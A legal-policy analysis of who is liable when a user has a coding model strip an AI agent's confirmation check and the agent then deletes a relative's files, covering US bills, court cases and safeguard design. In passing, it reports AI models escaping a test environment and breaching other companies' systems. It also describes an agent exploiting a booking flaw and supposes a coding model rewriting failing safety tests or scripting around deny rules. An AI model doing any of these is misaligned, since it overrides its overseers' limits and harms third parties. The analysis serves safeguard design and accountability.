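Before then, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, no statute dealt with autonomy as a defence, so judges would have had to decide whether it was valid. Air Canada had already tried the argument before a Canadian tribunal in 2024. It said the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions, and lost.

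According to the legislature's analysis of AB 316, developers and users are liable for harm under ordinary negligence law if their oversight or deployment of the system falls below a reasonable standard. AB 316 does not impose strict liability, and defendants may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or argue that others were at fault.

The same facts can support both the forbidden argument and the permitted ones. Maria cannot argue that nobody is to blame because the agent chose to delete the folder, but she can argue that a sensible user would not have expected "stop asking" to cover permanent deletion. That argument would be strong if she had only asked the agent to speed up. Similarly, the coding model's maker cannot escape blame by arguing that the model decided to remove the check, but it can point out that Maria asked for fewer interruptions.

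The statute probably changes few outcomes, since courts would seldom have let a defendant shift the blame to a program that nobody can sue. But it does stop lawyers from making that argument to a jury.

Congress might still override AB 316. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Whether AB 316 would survive depends on how the final text defines those laws. The brother's negligence claim does not depend on AB 316, but a broad federal override could affect that claim too.

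### The AI LEAD Act: who would be liable, and for what

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and defines them to include nearly any software that uses algorithms to make or assist decisions, so both agent software and a coding model would qualify.

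A deployer is anyone who uses or operates such a product, including for "personal or commercial use". Maria is therefore a deployer, although the EU AI Act leaves her out. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" the product. Read literally, "owns" would make many home users developers, and the separate rules for deployers would have little effect. A court would probably avoid that reading, especially since another clause says that deployers who license a product are not liable merely for owning or using it.

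The claimant can sue a developer on four grounds:

- The developer took too little care over the design.
- It took too little care over instructions or warnings.
- The product did not match an express promise.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was sold or distributed, even if the developer took every possible care.

The last of these, strict liability, would reach further than section 402A of the 1965 *Restatement*, which covers only businesses. The bill refers to "sale or distribution", which includes a free download, and has no exemption for open-source software or unpaid work. An unincorporated association counts as a person that can be sued, so a loose group of volunteers could be a defendant.

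The bill also covers more kinds of loss. Harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the neighbour could claim the plumber's fee, which he cannot recover under section 402A or the European directive. The brother could seek compensation for distress as well as for the files, but the clause on distress ends with an ambiguous condition, "highly offensive to a reasonable person". This may apply to distress, or only to the last item in the clause, the distortion of someone's behaviour.

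### When a user's change is a substantial modification

A deployer who makes a substantial modification is liable as if she were the developer. The definition has three parts, all of which must be present:

1. The deployer made the change deliberately.
2. The developer had neither authorised it nor reasonably anticipated it when the product left the developer's control.
3. The change alters the product's purpose, use, function, design or intended manner of use.

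A change that only reduces risk does not count.

Maria's edit easily meets the third condition, because deleting a check alters the program's design. Whether she made the change deliberately depends on her wording. It was deliberate if she named the check, less so if she said "stop asking," and hardly so if she asked only for more speed.

The second condition would probably settle most cases. The maintainer of a project such as NanoClaw would argue, as it would under New York's *Robinson* rule, that inviting changes does not authorise users to remove safety checks. That would not be enough here, because a change that the developer reasonably anticipated is not substantial even if the developer disapproved of it. If owners had posted on forums before Maria's download that they wanted to stop the prompts, those posts could be enough to show that the maintainer should have anticipated the change,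 though they would not help the brother in New York.

Another clause further weakens the developer's position, because under it a use the developer intends is neither a substantial modification nor misuse. If the developer specifies no intended use, the court infers one from the target market and how the product was distributed. When a maintainer gives source code to people who cannot program and recommends a coding model for changing it, the intended use surely includes such changes.

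So if the product page invites changes like Maria's, she is unlikely to be liable as a developer, and responsibility stays with the maintainer. The bill also requires the court to dismiss her from the federal case if she asks, provided that the developer is before the court and able to pay. The case would then continue against the people who wrote the check, even though Maria was the one who wanted it removed.

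The maintainer could still win, because the brother has to prove careless design, a poor warning, a broken promise or a defect, and an invitation to alter the program proves none of these. He could also sue Maria for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

The bill's test of what the developer anticipated applies at the moment the program leaves the company's control. If the company hosts the program, that moment never arrives.

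If the maintainer had prohibited removal of the check and had good reason to think that owners would leave it alone, and Maria had asked for its removal by name, her change might be substantial. She would then be liable as a developer for a program she cannot read. If she used the program only at home, she would have one good argument against strict liability, which requires a defect at the time of "sale or distribution", because she distributed nothing. If she shared her version, she would lose that argument, and the stranger could hold her strictly liable even though she posted it free and as a hobby. The European directive, by contrast, applies strict liability only to commercial activity.

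### What "solely" leaves to the developer

Under the bill, when a modification is substantial, the developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused by" it. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary of the bill by the law firm Leake & Andersson, omits the word "solely", which makes the exception look much wider than it is.

Maria's brother lost his photographs because her edit removed the confirmation check, the agent mistook his archive for clutter, and the program erased it beyond recovery. He would argue that the edit was only one of three causes. The developer would reply that every agent makes mistakes and the check existed to catch them, so the edit was the only thing wrong with the product. The bill's wording favours the brother because the exception depends on what caused the harm, not on how many defects the product had. On his reading, though, the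 exception would almost never apply to a missing safeguard, since a safeguard matters only when something else goes wrong. A judge might read "solely" more loosely to give the exception some effect.

The exception does not cover the other three grounds, so the brother could still claim careless design and inadequate warnings. For a design claim, he would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design, and his best candidate would again be one that keeps deleted files for a while.

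### Volunteers without a disclaimer

Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act makes terms unenforceable if they waive any right or unreasonably limit liability under the bill. The MIT licence's refusal of "any claim" looks more like a waiver than a limit on liability. If a court treats it as a waiver, the maintainers of free agent software would face strict liability without their usual disclaimer. Volunteers could argue that it is reasonable for unpaid maintainers to limit their liability, but the bill's reasonableness test applies only to limits, not waivers.

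The senators probably didn't want this. The bill's findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them and the burden that unpredictable liability places on small businesses, but not unpaid programmers. An exemption for non-commercial work, like the one in Europe, would be easy to add.

Users of free software would also risk liability for harm unrelated to any changes they made. If the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, a court may hold the deployer liable "to the same extent that the developer would have been". Volunteers with no money could well fit that description, so Maria might have to pay for faults in a program she had never altered. She would have a right to reimbursement from the developer, but she could not collect from a project with no money.

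If both are at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" its own conduct caused. That phrase combines two conflicting rules. In the earlier example, the brother could collect $10,000 from the maintainer under joint and several liability, but only $4,000 if the maintainer were liable just for its portion. The words "portion of harm" suggest the smaller sum, but the sponsors should specify which rule applies.

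The bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. A lawsuit under the bill could therefore concern an agent that someone altered in 2026, before the bill became law.

### Two proposals from autumn 2026

The newer proposals respond to agents that broke into computers. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, without direct human instruction. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The three lawyers ask whether a company can be liable under the Computer Fraud and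 Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, when an autonomous agent breaks in. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself.

Hawley held a Senate hearing on such attacks on 30 September and announced the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, the next day. The fullest account of its terms is a Chinese-language report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the hacking statute and expose operators and developers to criminal and civil liability. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The report describes the standard for operators as a mixture of knowledge and recklessness, which is a higher threshold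 than ordinary carelessness.

This would do little for Maria's brother, because her agent already had access to the shared drive and deleted his files without breaking into anything. The Australian gym case is closer to hacking, since that agent exploited a flaw in a booking system to remove a stranger from a waitlist. If this had happened in the United States, the owner could have argued that he neither knew of the flaw nor expected the agent to use it. The size of the stranger's loss would be another obstacle to a claim, because private suits under the current hacking statute usually require losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

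The standard for developers could matter more for agents that users have altered. If an owner had a coding model remove an agent's restriction on network access, and the agent then broke into a neighbour's computer, the maintainer would argue that the restriction was a reasonable safeguard. The prosecutor would question whether a safeguard is reasonable when the owner can remove it with one sentence in a chat.

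Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The brother and the neighbour are third parties in the ordinary sense, so such a rule could give them a claim without proof of carelessness, if it covers losses like theirs.

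Its value to them would depend on how the final text treats alterations. Without an exception for alterations, the maintainer would be liable for harm caused by changes a stranger's coding model made to its program. With a broad exception, a developer could escape liability by pointing to almost any change its user had made.

The same problem is harder with models that people can download, because users can remove a model's safety training as well as edit the program around it. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a modification does not count as a "substantial alteration" if the developer of an advanced model knew or should have known that the release would enable it. It is common knowledge that people remove the refusals from downloadable models, so a company that published one would remain exposed to liability for most of the altered versions. The rule would be severe, but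 companies would know about that exposure before they released anything.

| Measure | Standard of fault | Who is covered | Altered agents and open models | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Leaves existing standards in place and bars the autonomy defence | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Covers people who modify AI; no open-source exemption | In force in California since January 2026 |
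| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, broken promises and strict liability | Developers and deployers, including private users | Liability can shift for an unauthorised and unanticipated change; no open-source exemption | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reasonable safeguards for developers; knowledge and recklessness for operators | Developers and operators of agents that hack | No special rule reported | Announced 1 October 2026 |
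| CLAIM Act | Liability even with reasonable care | Developers | No special rule reported | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |

None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. In August 2026, the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk still listed the AI LEAD Act as at the introduced stage. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) also describes the Hawley-Murphy bill as introduced. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. The AI LEAD Act would then also need a new Democratic sponsor, because Durbin is retiring.

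### What officials have said

According to Reuters, the chair of the FTC took the view on 25 September 2026 that AI agents are tools carrying out someone's instructions. On this view, as under AB 316, an agent cannot take the blame for what it does. That leaves open whose instructions the agent is carrying out, which is the hard question when a user, a model's maker and a maintainer have all shaped them.

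Calling a program a tool does not necessarily protect its supplier. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. The judge did so because the applicant alleged that the software took part in deciding whom to reject and did not just apply employers' criteria mechanically. The ruling interprets employment law, so it is only an analogy, but a coding model that treats "stop asking" as covering permanent deletions has also done more than apply criteria someone gave it.

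Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." Such liability would favour the brother, but Bessent was stating a policy preference, not a rule a court could apply. An altered agent has several creators. The maintainer built the program, and the coding model generated the edit at the request of a woman who regards herself as a customer.

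In practice, the administration has also focused on companies so far. Eastland reports that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers on 9 October to disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. The same article quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they tell models to do.

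Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility can be divided among several parties, including the model maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task. Such lists quickly become outdated. Maria, for example, is both the customiser and the user, because she customised her agent by giving it a task.

In a law review comment, Pearson (2026) proposes shielding users from negligence claims, arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable for ordinary people to answer for. That is fair to an owner who asked for more speed and lost a safety check as a result. It is much less fair to the brother if Maria had been told what the check protected and had it removed anyway. If the shield covered both cases, he would have to prove a case against a company, or against volunteers with no money to pay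 him.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns of the opposite failure, in which agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." Maria's case is somewhat different, because her brother can at least accuse her of carelessness. But if she had asked only for more speed, the model's maker had tested carefully for edits of this kind, and the maintainer's design was sound, nobody would have been negligent. Her brother would then bear the loss unless he could prove a product defect. AB 316 would not help him, because it removes a defense without creating a new basis for liability. Whether developers should pay in such cases without proof of fault is a separate question.

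### What courts have decided about agents

PYMNTS (2026) noted in February that judges have begun to apply older statutes to agents, including the federal hacking law and a California privacy act. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to stop its Comet browser from entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while the case continued. The customers had given permission, but Amazon had not. The judge treated Perplexity, rather than the shoppers who had asked for help, as the party gaining access. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

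That reasoning would help somebody suing the company in the hosted variant, since it focuses on the company rather than the customer who typed the request. It is less useful against volunteers, who do not operate the agent after Maria downloads it. Also, the Perplexity dispute was about permission to enter a website, and nobody claimed a shopper had changed how the browser worked.

None of these rulings concerns an agent that its user had changed. A small-claims court may have decided such a case without publishing an opinion, but Maria's brother couldn't cite that decision as precedent. His lawyer would have to start with the cases about machine guards.

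## Do developers owe safeguards against unsafe changes?

To win a design claim, Maria's brother has to propose a safer design that was affordable, would have kept the agent useful and would have prevented the loss. The proposal can cover the agent software, the coding model or both, but it has to be as concrete as the $200 controls in *Robinson*.

The documentation of existing agents helps him, because a company will have trouble arguing that a safeguard is impractical if another company already ships it. He will find it harder to show that the safeguard would have saved his photographs, because an owner who can remove one check by asking may be able to remove another the same way.

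### Telling the owner before the change

The simplest safeguard is to tell Maria what an edit will do before the model makes it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's plan mode, the model reads the code and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit anything until the user approves. Users seem to take these proposals seriously. They reject 39 percent of plans, according to the software vendor Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's data, but approve 97 percent of individual permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Part of the gap may exist only because a plan contains more to disagree with.

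Maria also has to understand the plan. "Remove the approval gate from the delivery module" would be accurate but useless to her, whereas she might stop if she read "The agent will be able to erase your brother's photographs without asking you."

Plan mode is optional, and most interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, where a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode also encourages the coding model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a skill relies on them. NanoClaw's /customize skill relies on such questions, but an owner who types her request directly into Claude Code may get the edit without being asked which prompts annoy her. A maintainer who expects owners to use a coding model could add a standing instruction, a few sentences long, telling the model to explain such edits before making them.

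A separate confirmation for dangerous changes is harder to skip. OpenClaw lets an owner require human approval for every settings change the agent requests, even in a full-access session, and removing that requirement also needs human approval. Maria could still remove it without leaving the chat, but only by approving that specific change. What appears to be an older version of OpenClaw's instructions required owners to leave the chat and approve changes in a separate control screen. A claimant would cite that version as proof that the stricter design was feasible.

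The information shown in the confirmation also matters. OpenClaw's approval cards can show how many people a message will reach or how much a payment will cost, if the tool making the request supplies that information. The documentation lists such summaries for messages, payments and posts to outside sites, but none for deletions.

### A coding model that warns or declines

According to Anthropic, the classifier in auto mode blocks actions that escalate beyond the user's request. This could help if Maria had asked only for more speed, since removing a safety check goes well beyond that request. The classifier would probably not stop an edit she had asked for. Anthropic also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety."

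A model maker could train its model to refuse to remove safety checks, but that would be a poor general rule. An owner may be working on a test copy where a mistake would do no harm, or replacing the check with a better one. Someone with a tremor may struggle with every extra button a check adds. Owners could also switch to another model if theirs refused.

A narrower edit that kept the check for permanent deletions and messages to other people would serve Maria better. The model could tell her how to remove that check too. If she then insisted, the model should probably comply, and there would be a record of her decision.

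Maintainers can also use the coding tool's own restrictions. Claude Code almost never automatically approves edits to files on Anthropic's protected list, and a deny rule blocks an action in every permission mode, including the one that skips prompts. A project whose owners customise it with Claude Code could ship a deny rule for the file that contains its confirmation check. Telling Claude Code to "stop asking" would then not be enough by itself to remove the check, though an owner could delete the rule or use another tool, and a model might get round it by editing the file through a script.

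### Checks that the agent cannot reach

NanoClaw's *Security model* assumes that somebody will eventually trick the agent into following hostile instructions, so the software limits what a hijacked agent can do. Inside its container, the agent can read its configuration but cannot change it to give itself more access. It can use extra folders on the computer only if a list stored outside the project allows them, and it can write to them only if both the list and the request allow writing. If nobody is available to approve new software or tools, NanoClaw refuses the request.

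Read-only access would have saved the photographs whatever Maria had said about prompts. But she wanted the agent to clear space on the drive, and it needed permission to delete files to do that. The container also does little to help in her case, because the coding model that customises NanoClaw works outside it, with Maria's own access to the program. These barriers protect well against a stranger who manipulates the agent, but much less well against an owner who asks for the wrong thing.

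OpenClaw has a sandbox too, but its common pattern for a personal agent is full access with no sandbox, while a family or work agent gets a sandbox with read-only tools. Maria's agent is a personal one that can reach her brother's files. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each installation, so it offers little to a relative who never uses the agent but keeps files where it can delete them. Restricting tools is not enough either, as OpenClaw's *Policy as code* acknowledges, because an agent without its file-writing tool can still change files if it can run commands.

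The best evidence for a claimant may come from NVIDIA, which publishes a hardened set-up for OpenClaw. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, the core limits on what the agent can do to files cannot be changed while it is running, and changing them requires rebuilding the sandbox. Owners keep control but have to take an unusual step outside the chat, much like the left-handed thread in the New Jersey heater case.

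The maintainers would answer that this is too inconvenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability. A company has staff to do that, but Maria would ask a coding model to do it. The protection would then depend on the same model that removed her check.

### Tests, logs, defaults and undo

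An automated test could try to delete a file without approval and fail if the deletion succeeds. NanoClaw's /customize runs the relevant tests after each change, so this one would be easy to add. But a coding model that has just removed a check on request may treat the failing test as outdated and rewrite it. The test is useful only if the owner gets an explanation of the failure that she can understand.

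A log doesn't prevent unsafe changes unless someone reads it. OpenClaw keeps the latest 50,000 records of settings changes, including manual edits to the settings file, but this history doesn't cover edits to the source code. A short monthly notice, such as "your agent can currently delete files without asking", would probably protect Maria better than a complete record she never opens.

Defaults matter because many owners never change them. OpenClaw's *Security* claims "conservative defaults", which is fair for network access and messages from strangers but less fair for commands, which run without prompts by default. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes a middle course, in which commands on an approved list run at once and a reviewing model allows the others, refuses them with a reason or asks a person. OpenClaw announced this mode as a way to avoid "turning every command into a permanent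 yes." A claimant would ask why the mode is opt-in, and would also quote OpenClaw's advice that the safest pattern for outgoing messages is for the agent to draft and the person to approve.

Restoring the agent's old code would not bring back the photographs. The brother needed a delete command that kept files for 30 days in a recoverable folder, like those desktop computers have had since the 1980s. Maria is also unlikely to have this safeguard removed, because it never interrupts her. But files in the folder still take up space, so an agent told to clear space has a reason to empty it. Emptying the folder early would need its own confirmation.

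| Safeguard | Can the owner remove it by asking? | Would it have saved the photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation before the edit | Yes, by telling the model to skip it | Only if it had changed Maria's mind |
| Separate confirmation of dangerous changes | In OpenClaw's settings, only by approving that exact change; in source code, yes | Only if she had read it |
| Permission checks outside the agent's reach | Not through the agent, but a coding model with her access could do it | Yes, if they covered deletions |
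| Container with read-only files | As above | Yes, but the agent could not have tidied the drive |
| Automatic tests | Yes, if the model rewrites the test | Only if she had seen the failure and acted on it |
| Log of changes | An agent with broad access may be able to erase it | No, though it could help her brother prove his case |
| Recoverable deletion | Yes, but she has little reason to | Yes, unless the agent emptied the folder |
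| Safe defaults | Usually, sometimes with an approval step | No, because she changed the setting that mattered |
| Model that warns or declines | By insisting or by switching models | Perhaps, if it had offered a narrower edit |

### What a confirmation check is worth

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand defined negligence as failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Courts use the general idea more often than they do the calculation, but the calculation explains a lot about confirmation checks.

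The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that an unchecked agent has a 1 percent chance each year of permanently deleting something worth $10,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10,000, or $100 a year. The owner's time is worth $24 an hour, so reading a prompt for 15 seconds costs 10 cents, and clicking through it by reflex in 3 seconds costs 2 cents. The table compares three designs.

| Design | Prompts a year | Yearly cost | Share of bad deletions stopped | Expected loss avoided |
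|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only before permanent deletions | 100 | $10 | 80% | $80 |
| Ask before every action, 60 times a day | 21,900 | $438 | 5% | $5 |
| Keep deleted files for 30 days, without a prompt | 0 | $5 for storage | 90% | $90 |

A check that prompts the owner about twice a week costs $10 and saves $80, so a developer who leaves it out looks careless. At 60 prompts a day, the check costs $438 and saves only $5, because the owner has stopped reading them. If Maria's agent prompted her that often, she was right to want the check removed, and her brother's complaint should be about the design that annoyed her.

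The result depends heavily on what share of bad requests people notice. The twice-weekly check breaks even if they notice 10 percent. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). People blocked about 17 percent early in a session, which is above the break-even point, and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is below it.

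Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The test also concerned commands in a coding tool, and Maria might well read a rare question about family photographs more carefully. Still, a maintainer can no longer assume that a person who clicks "approve" has read the request. A reviewing model can't fully replace human approval either, since the classifier let through about one dangerous command in nine.

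The designs also affect one another's value. Once deleted files are recoverable, the expected loss falls to $10 a year, so a prompt that costs $10 and stops 80 percent of the loss saves only $8. There is then little reason to have the prompt for deletions. Messages can't be recalled in the same way, so the check on them remains as useful as before.

The formula adds up everyone's burdens, but here they fall on different people. Maria spends time on the prompts, and her brother loses the photographs. Even if she understands the risk perfectly, she will remove checks worth keeping when she considers only her own convenience. This is the best argument for expecting the agent's designers to provide safeguards.

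### Whether open code makes safeguards pointless

No ordinary design will stop a determined owner from removing a safeguard. If Maria names the check, reads a clear warning and insists, she can have it removed, or she can install somebody else's version without it. Maintainers can object that a court would achieve nothing by requiring a safeguard that anyone with the source code can delete, but design law doesn't demand the impossible. In *Liriano*, the New York Court of Appeals accepted that a tamper-proof machine may not be feasible, and still let the warning claim proceed.

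Most owners who say "stop asking" want fewer prompts and aren't set on removing any particular check. They lose the check on deletions because it is in the same piece of code as the check on calendar entries. The maintainer could guard against this accidental removal by writing two separate, clearly named checks and providing a setting that reduces prompts without affecting the check on deletions. A coding model looking for the easiest way to carry out the request would probably change that setting instead of the code.

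Accidental removal is therefore easy to remedy, and deliberate removal mostly needs no remedy, since the person responsible is then obvious. The objection also does not apply to a hosted service, whose customers can edit the code only through the company, or to the maker of a hosted coding model, since opening the agent's code does not open the model.

### Where the duty should fall

Yao would place it on developers. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent has to have four features:

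1. Before a high-risk action, it describes the action and waits for approval. High-risk means irreversible, affecting other people, or having serious financial or legal consequences.
2. When it gives advice that someone may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During long tasks, it checks that it is still pursuing what the user wanted.
4. It keeps tamper-evident logs of prompts, approvals and actions.

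A judge can check whether these features exist without understanding the model, which is a great practical advantage of the standard. But a developer could also meet the standard with a prompt that everyone approves without reading. Yao accepts that users may become habituated to such gates and calls for experiments. Before those experiments are done, courts could ask the developer how often its gate stopped a bad action in testing, and treat the lack of any answer as a sign of carelessness.

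Under Yao's standard, owners can relax the gates. A waiver that is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk may increase the owner's share of the blame, but it is never blanket permission for acts with legal consequences. "Stop asking" was hardly specific, and the one-line report was not enough to inform Maria.

The standard misses her case because it guards high-risk actions, and a coding model's edit to a file does not look like one. The edit is reversible and does no immediate harm, but the gate was gone when the agent reached an irreversible action a week later. The standard should count removing or weakening a gate as a high-risk action in itself.

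A related proposal in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) is that courts should treat an AI system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care, and use it to divide blame among developers, those who retrain a model, deployers and users. In Maria's case, a court would have to look at both the architecture the maintainers released and the one that remained after the edit.

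Any negligence rule leaves the brother uncompensated if everyone took reasonable care. Strict liability could cover such cases, and it would give makers a reason to look for safeguards that no court has thought of. According to Yao, the law professor David Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable rule for advanced AI. Yao prefers a fault-based rule but concedes that strict liability serves victims better when there is no usable record of what happened.

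The standard reply, from *Robinson*, is that the maker would be insuring customers against their own decisions. A maker in that position might lock its software against all changes, which would be a real loss to the many owners who alter theirs harmlessly. The reply is weaker the further the model's edit goes beyond what the owner requested. With the invented figures, a company that kept deleted files recoverable would add about $10 a year to each subscription to cover the remaining losses, which does not look ruinous. Volunteers don't charge for subscriptions, so they could not cover the losses this way.

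A no-fault fund would compensate victims from a levy on developers, without anyone having to decide who was to blame. New Zealand has compensated accidental injuries this way since the 1970s, but its scheme doesn't cover lost property. A fund makes sense where losses are serious and nobody can determine the cause. For smaller losses such as deleted photographs, running the fund could cost more than it pays out. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount.

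Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, instead argues that an agent's owner is responsible for everything except serious bugs, for which providers remain answerable. His argument uses Promise Theory, which models a system as independent parts that can each make commitments only for themselves. Whoever receives an output can accept or refuse it, so responsibility passes to the recipient. The model did not have to answer the prompt, the agent software did not have to act on the answer, and the owner did not have to use the agent.

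This makes a good deal of sense. Maria connected the shared drive, and only she and her brother knew that the archive had no copy. But her power to refuse could protect nobody if she didn't know what she was accepting, and one line about fewer prompts did not tell her. Burgess relies on terms of use to transfer the risk to users, but the brother never agreed to any. Burgess does allow that negligent policies can shift the blame, and that we should ask whether the agent's creators promised reasonable safeguards and kept that promise. With these allowances, his principle is closer to ordinary negligence than it first appears. It also fits the hosted variant well, since the host is downstream of the model and decides which of its edits to run.

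People who defend the freedom to alter one's own software worry that every barrier that slows Maria also slows a security researcher, a repairer or an owner who does not trust the maker's defaults. Requiring developers to lock their code would make these people dependent on the companies they are trying to check. This argument succeeds against locks but not against warnings, separate checks or recoverable deletion, which leave the owner free to do as she likes. It also applies only to an owner's own software, and the files in Maria's case belonged to her brother.

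### What to ask of a volunteer, a company and a model maker

Reasonable care depends on what a person can know and afford, so a single list of duties for everyone would be a mistake.

A court might fairly expect volunteer developers to document honestly which checks exist and what each protects, avoid updates that silently disable one, and pass on dangers they learn about. Using a recoverable delete command and keeping the deletion check separate from the others take little extra work. It would be unreasonable to expect volunteers to study how owners respond to prompts, keep logs for strangers or answer for versions they have never seen.

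A funded company can do those studies. If it advertises that users can change the agent by talking to it, it should try obvious requests, such as "stop asking", on its own product and check which safeguards disappear. It can measure how quickly owners approve prompts and remove the ones nobody reads. It can put the narrower setting where a coding model will find it and offer the dangerous one separately. A company that hosts the agent can also keep backups, store the logs where the agent cannot alter them, and refuse to let a customer's chat remove the last protection for other people's files. All of this applies even if the program is free, since a free product that brings in investors is still a business.

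The model maker is best placed to act when an edit is made, because its model edits thousands of agents and writes the messages their owners read. It could assemble a thousand sample programs with safety checks, give the model vague requests to make them quieter or faster, and measure how often it removes a check without saying what the check protected. A single improvement in training would then help the owners of every agent the model edits, including those whose maintainers do nothing. If the model maker had run such tests and its model had plainly warned Maria, the maker should have a strong defence.

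These duties would not make the maker of the coding model responsible for the rest of the agent's design. They also would not excuse Maria, because she is responsible for refusing the safer choice once it has been offered to her in words she understands.

### Whether insurance could fill the gap

Dividing blame correctly does not compensate the victim if the person at fault has no money. Yao relies on tort law to settle who is responsible and on insurance to pay for the harm, and suggests that insurers could use interaction logs to set premiums. An agent with working gates would cost less to insure than one without. The market has started with businesses, and in March 2026 HSB, part of Munich Re, announced AI liability cover for small firms.

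Maria might already have some cover through a household policy, since many include liability for careless damage to other people's property. It is as unclear under these policies as it is in court whether deleted files count as property, and the fee the neighbour wasted on a plumber probably isn't covered. Insurers will probably also start asking about agents, as they already do about dogs.

An insurance premium could correct the imbalance between Maria's time and her brother's loss. With the invented figures, an agent without safeguards costs at least $100 a year to insure, and one with recoverable deletion costs about $10. The $90 saving gives Maria a reason to keep a safeguard that otherwise protects only someone else. But the insurer would have to know that the safeguard was still there, and it has no claims history for a program with only one copy. It might exclude altered agents altogether,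 which would leave the brother uninsured against this accident. An insurer could reasonably cover changes that leave a short list of checks intact, provided the agent software could report that those checks still worked.

Volunteers are harder to insure because their product earns no money to pay the premium. A foundation that holds the project could buy one policy for all its contributors, with money from the companies that profit when people run agents. The policy would have to cover legal defence as well as damages.
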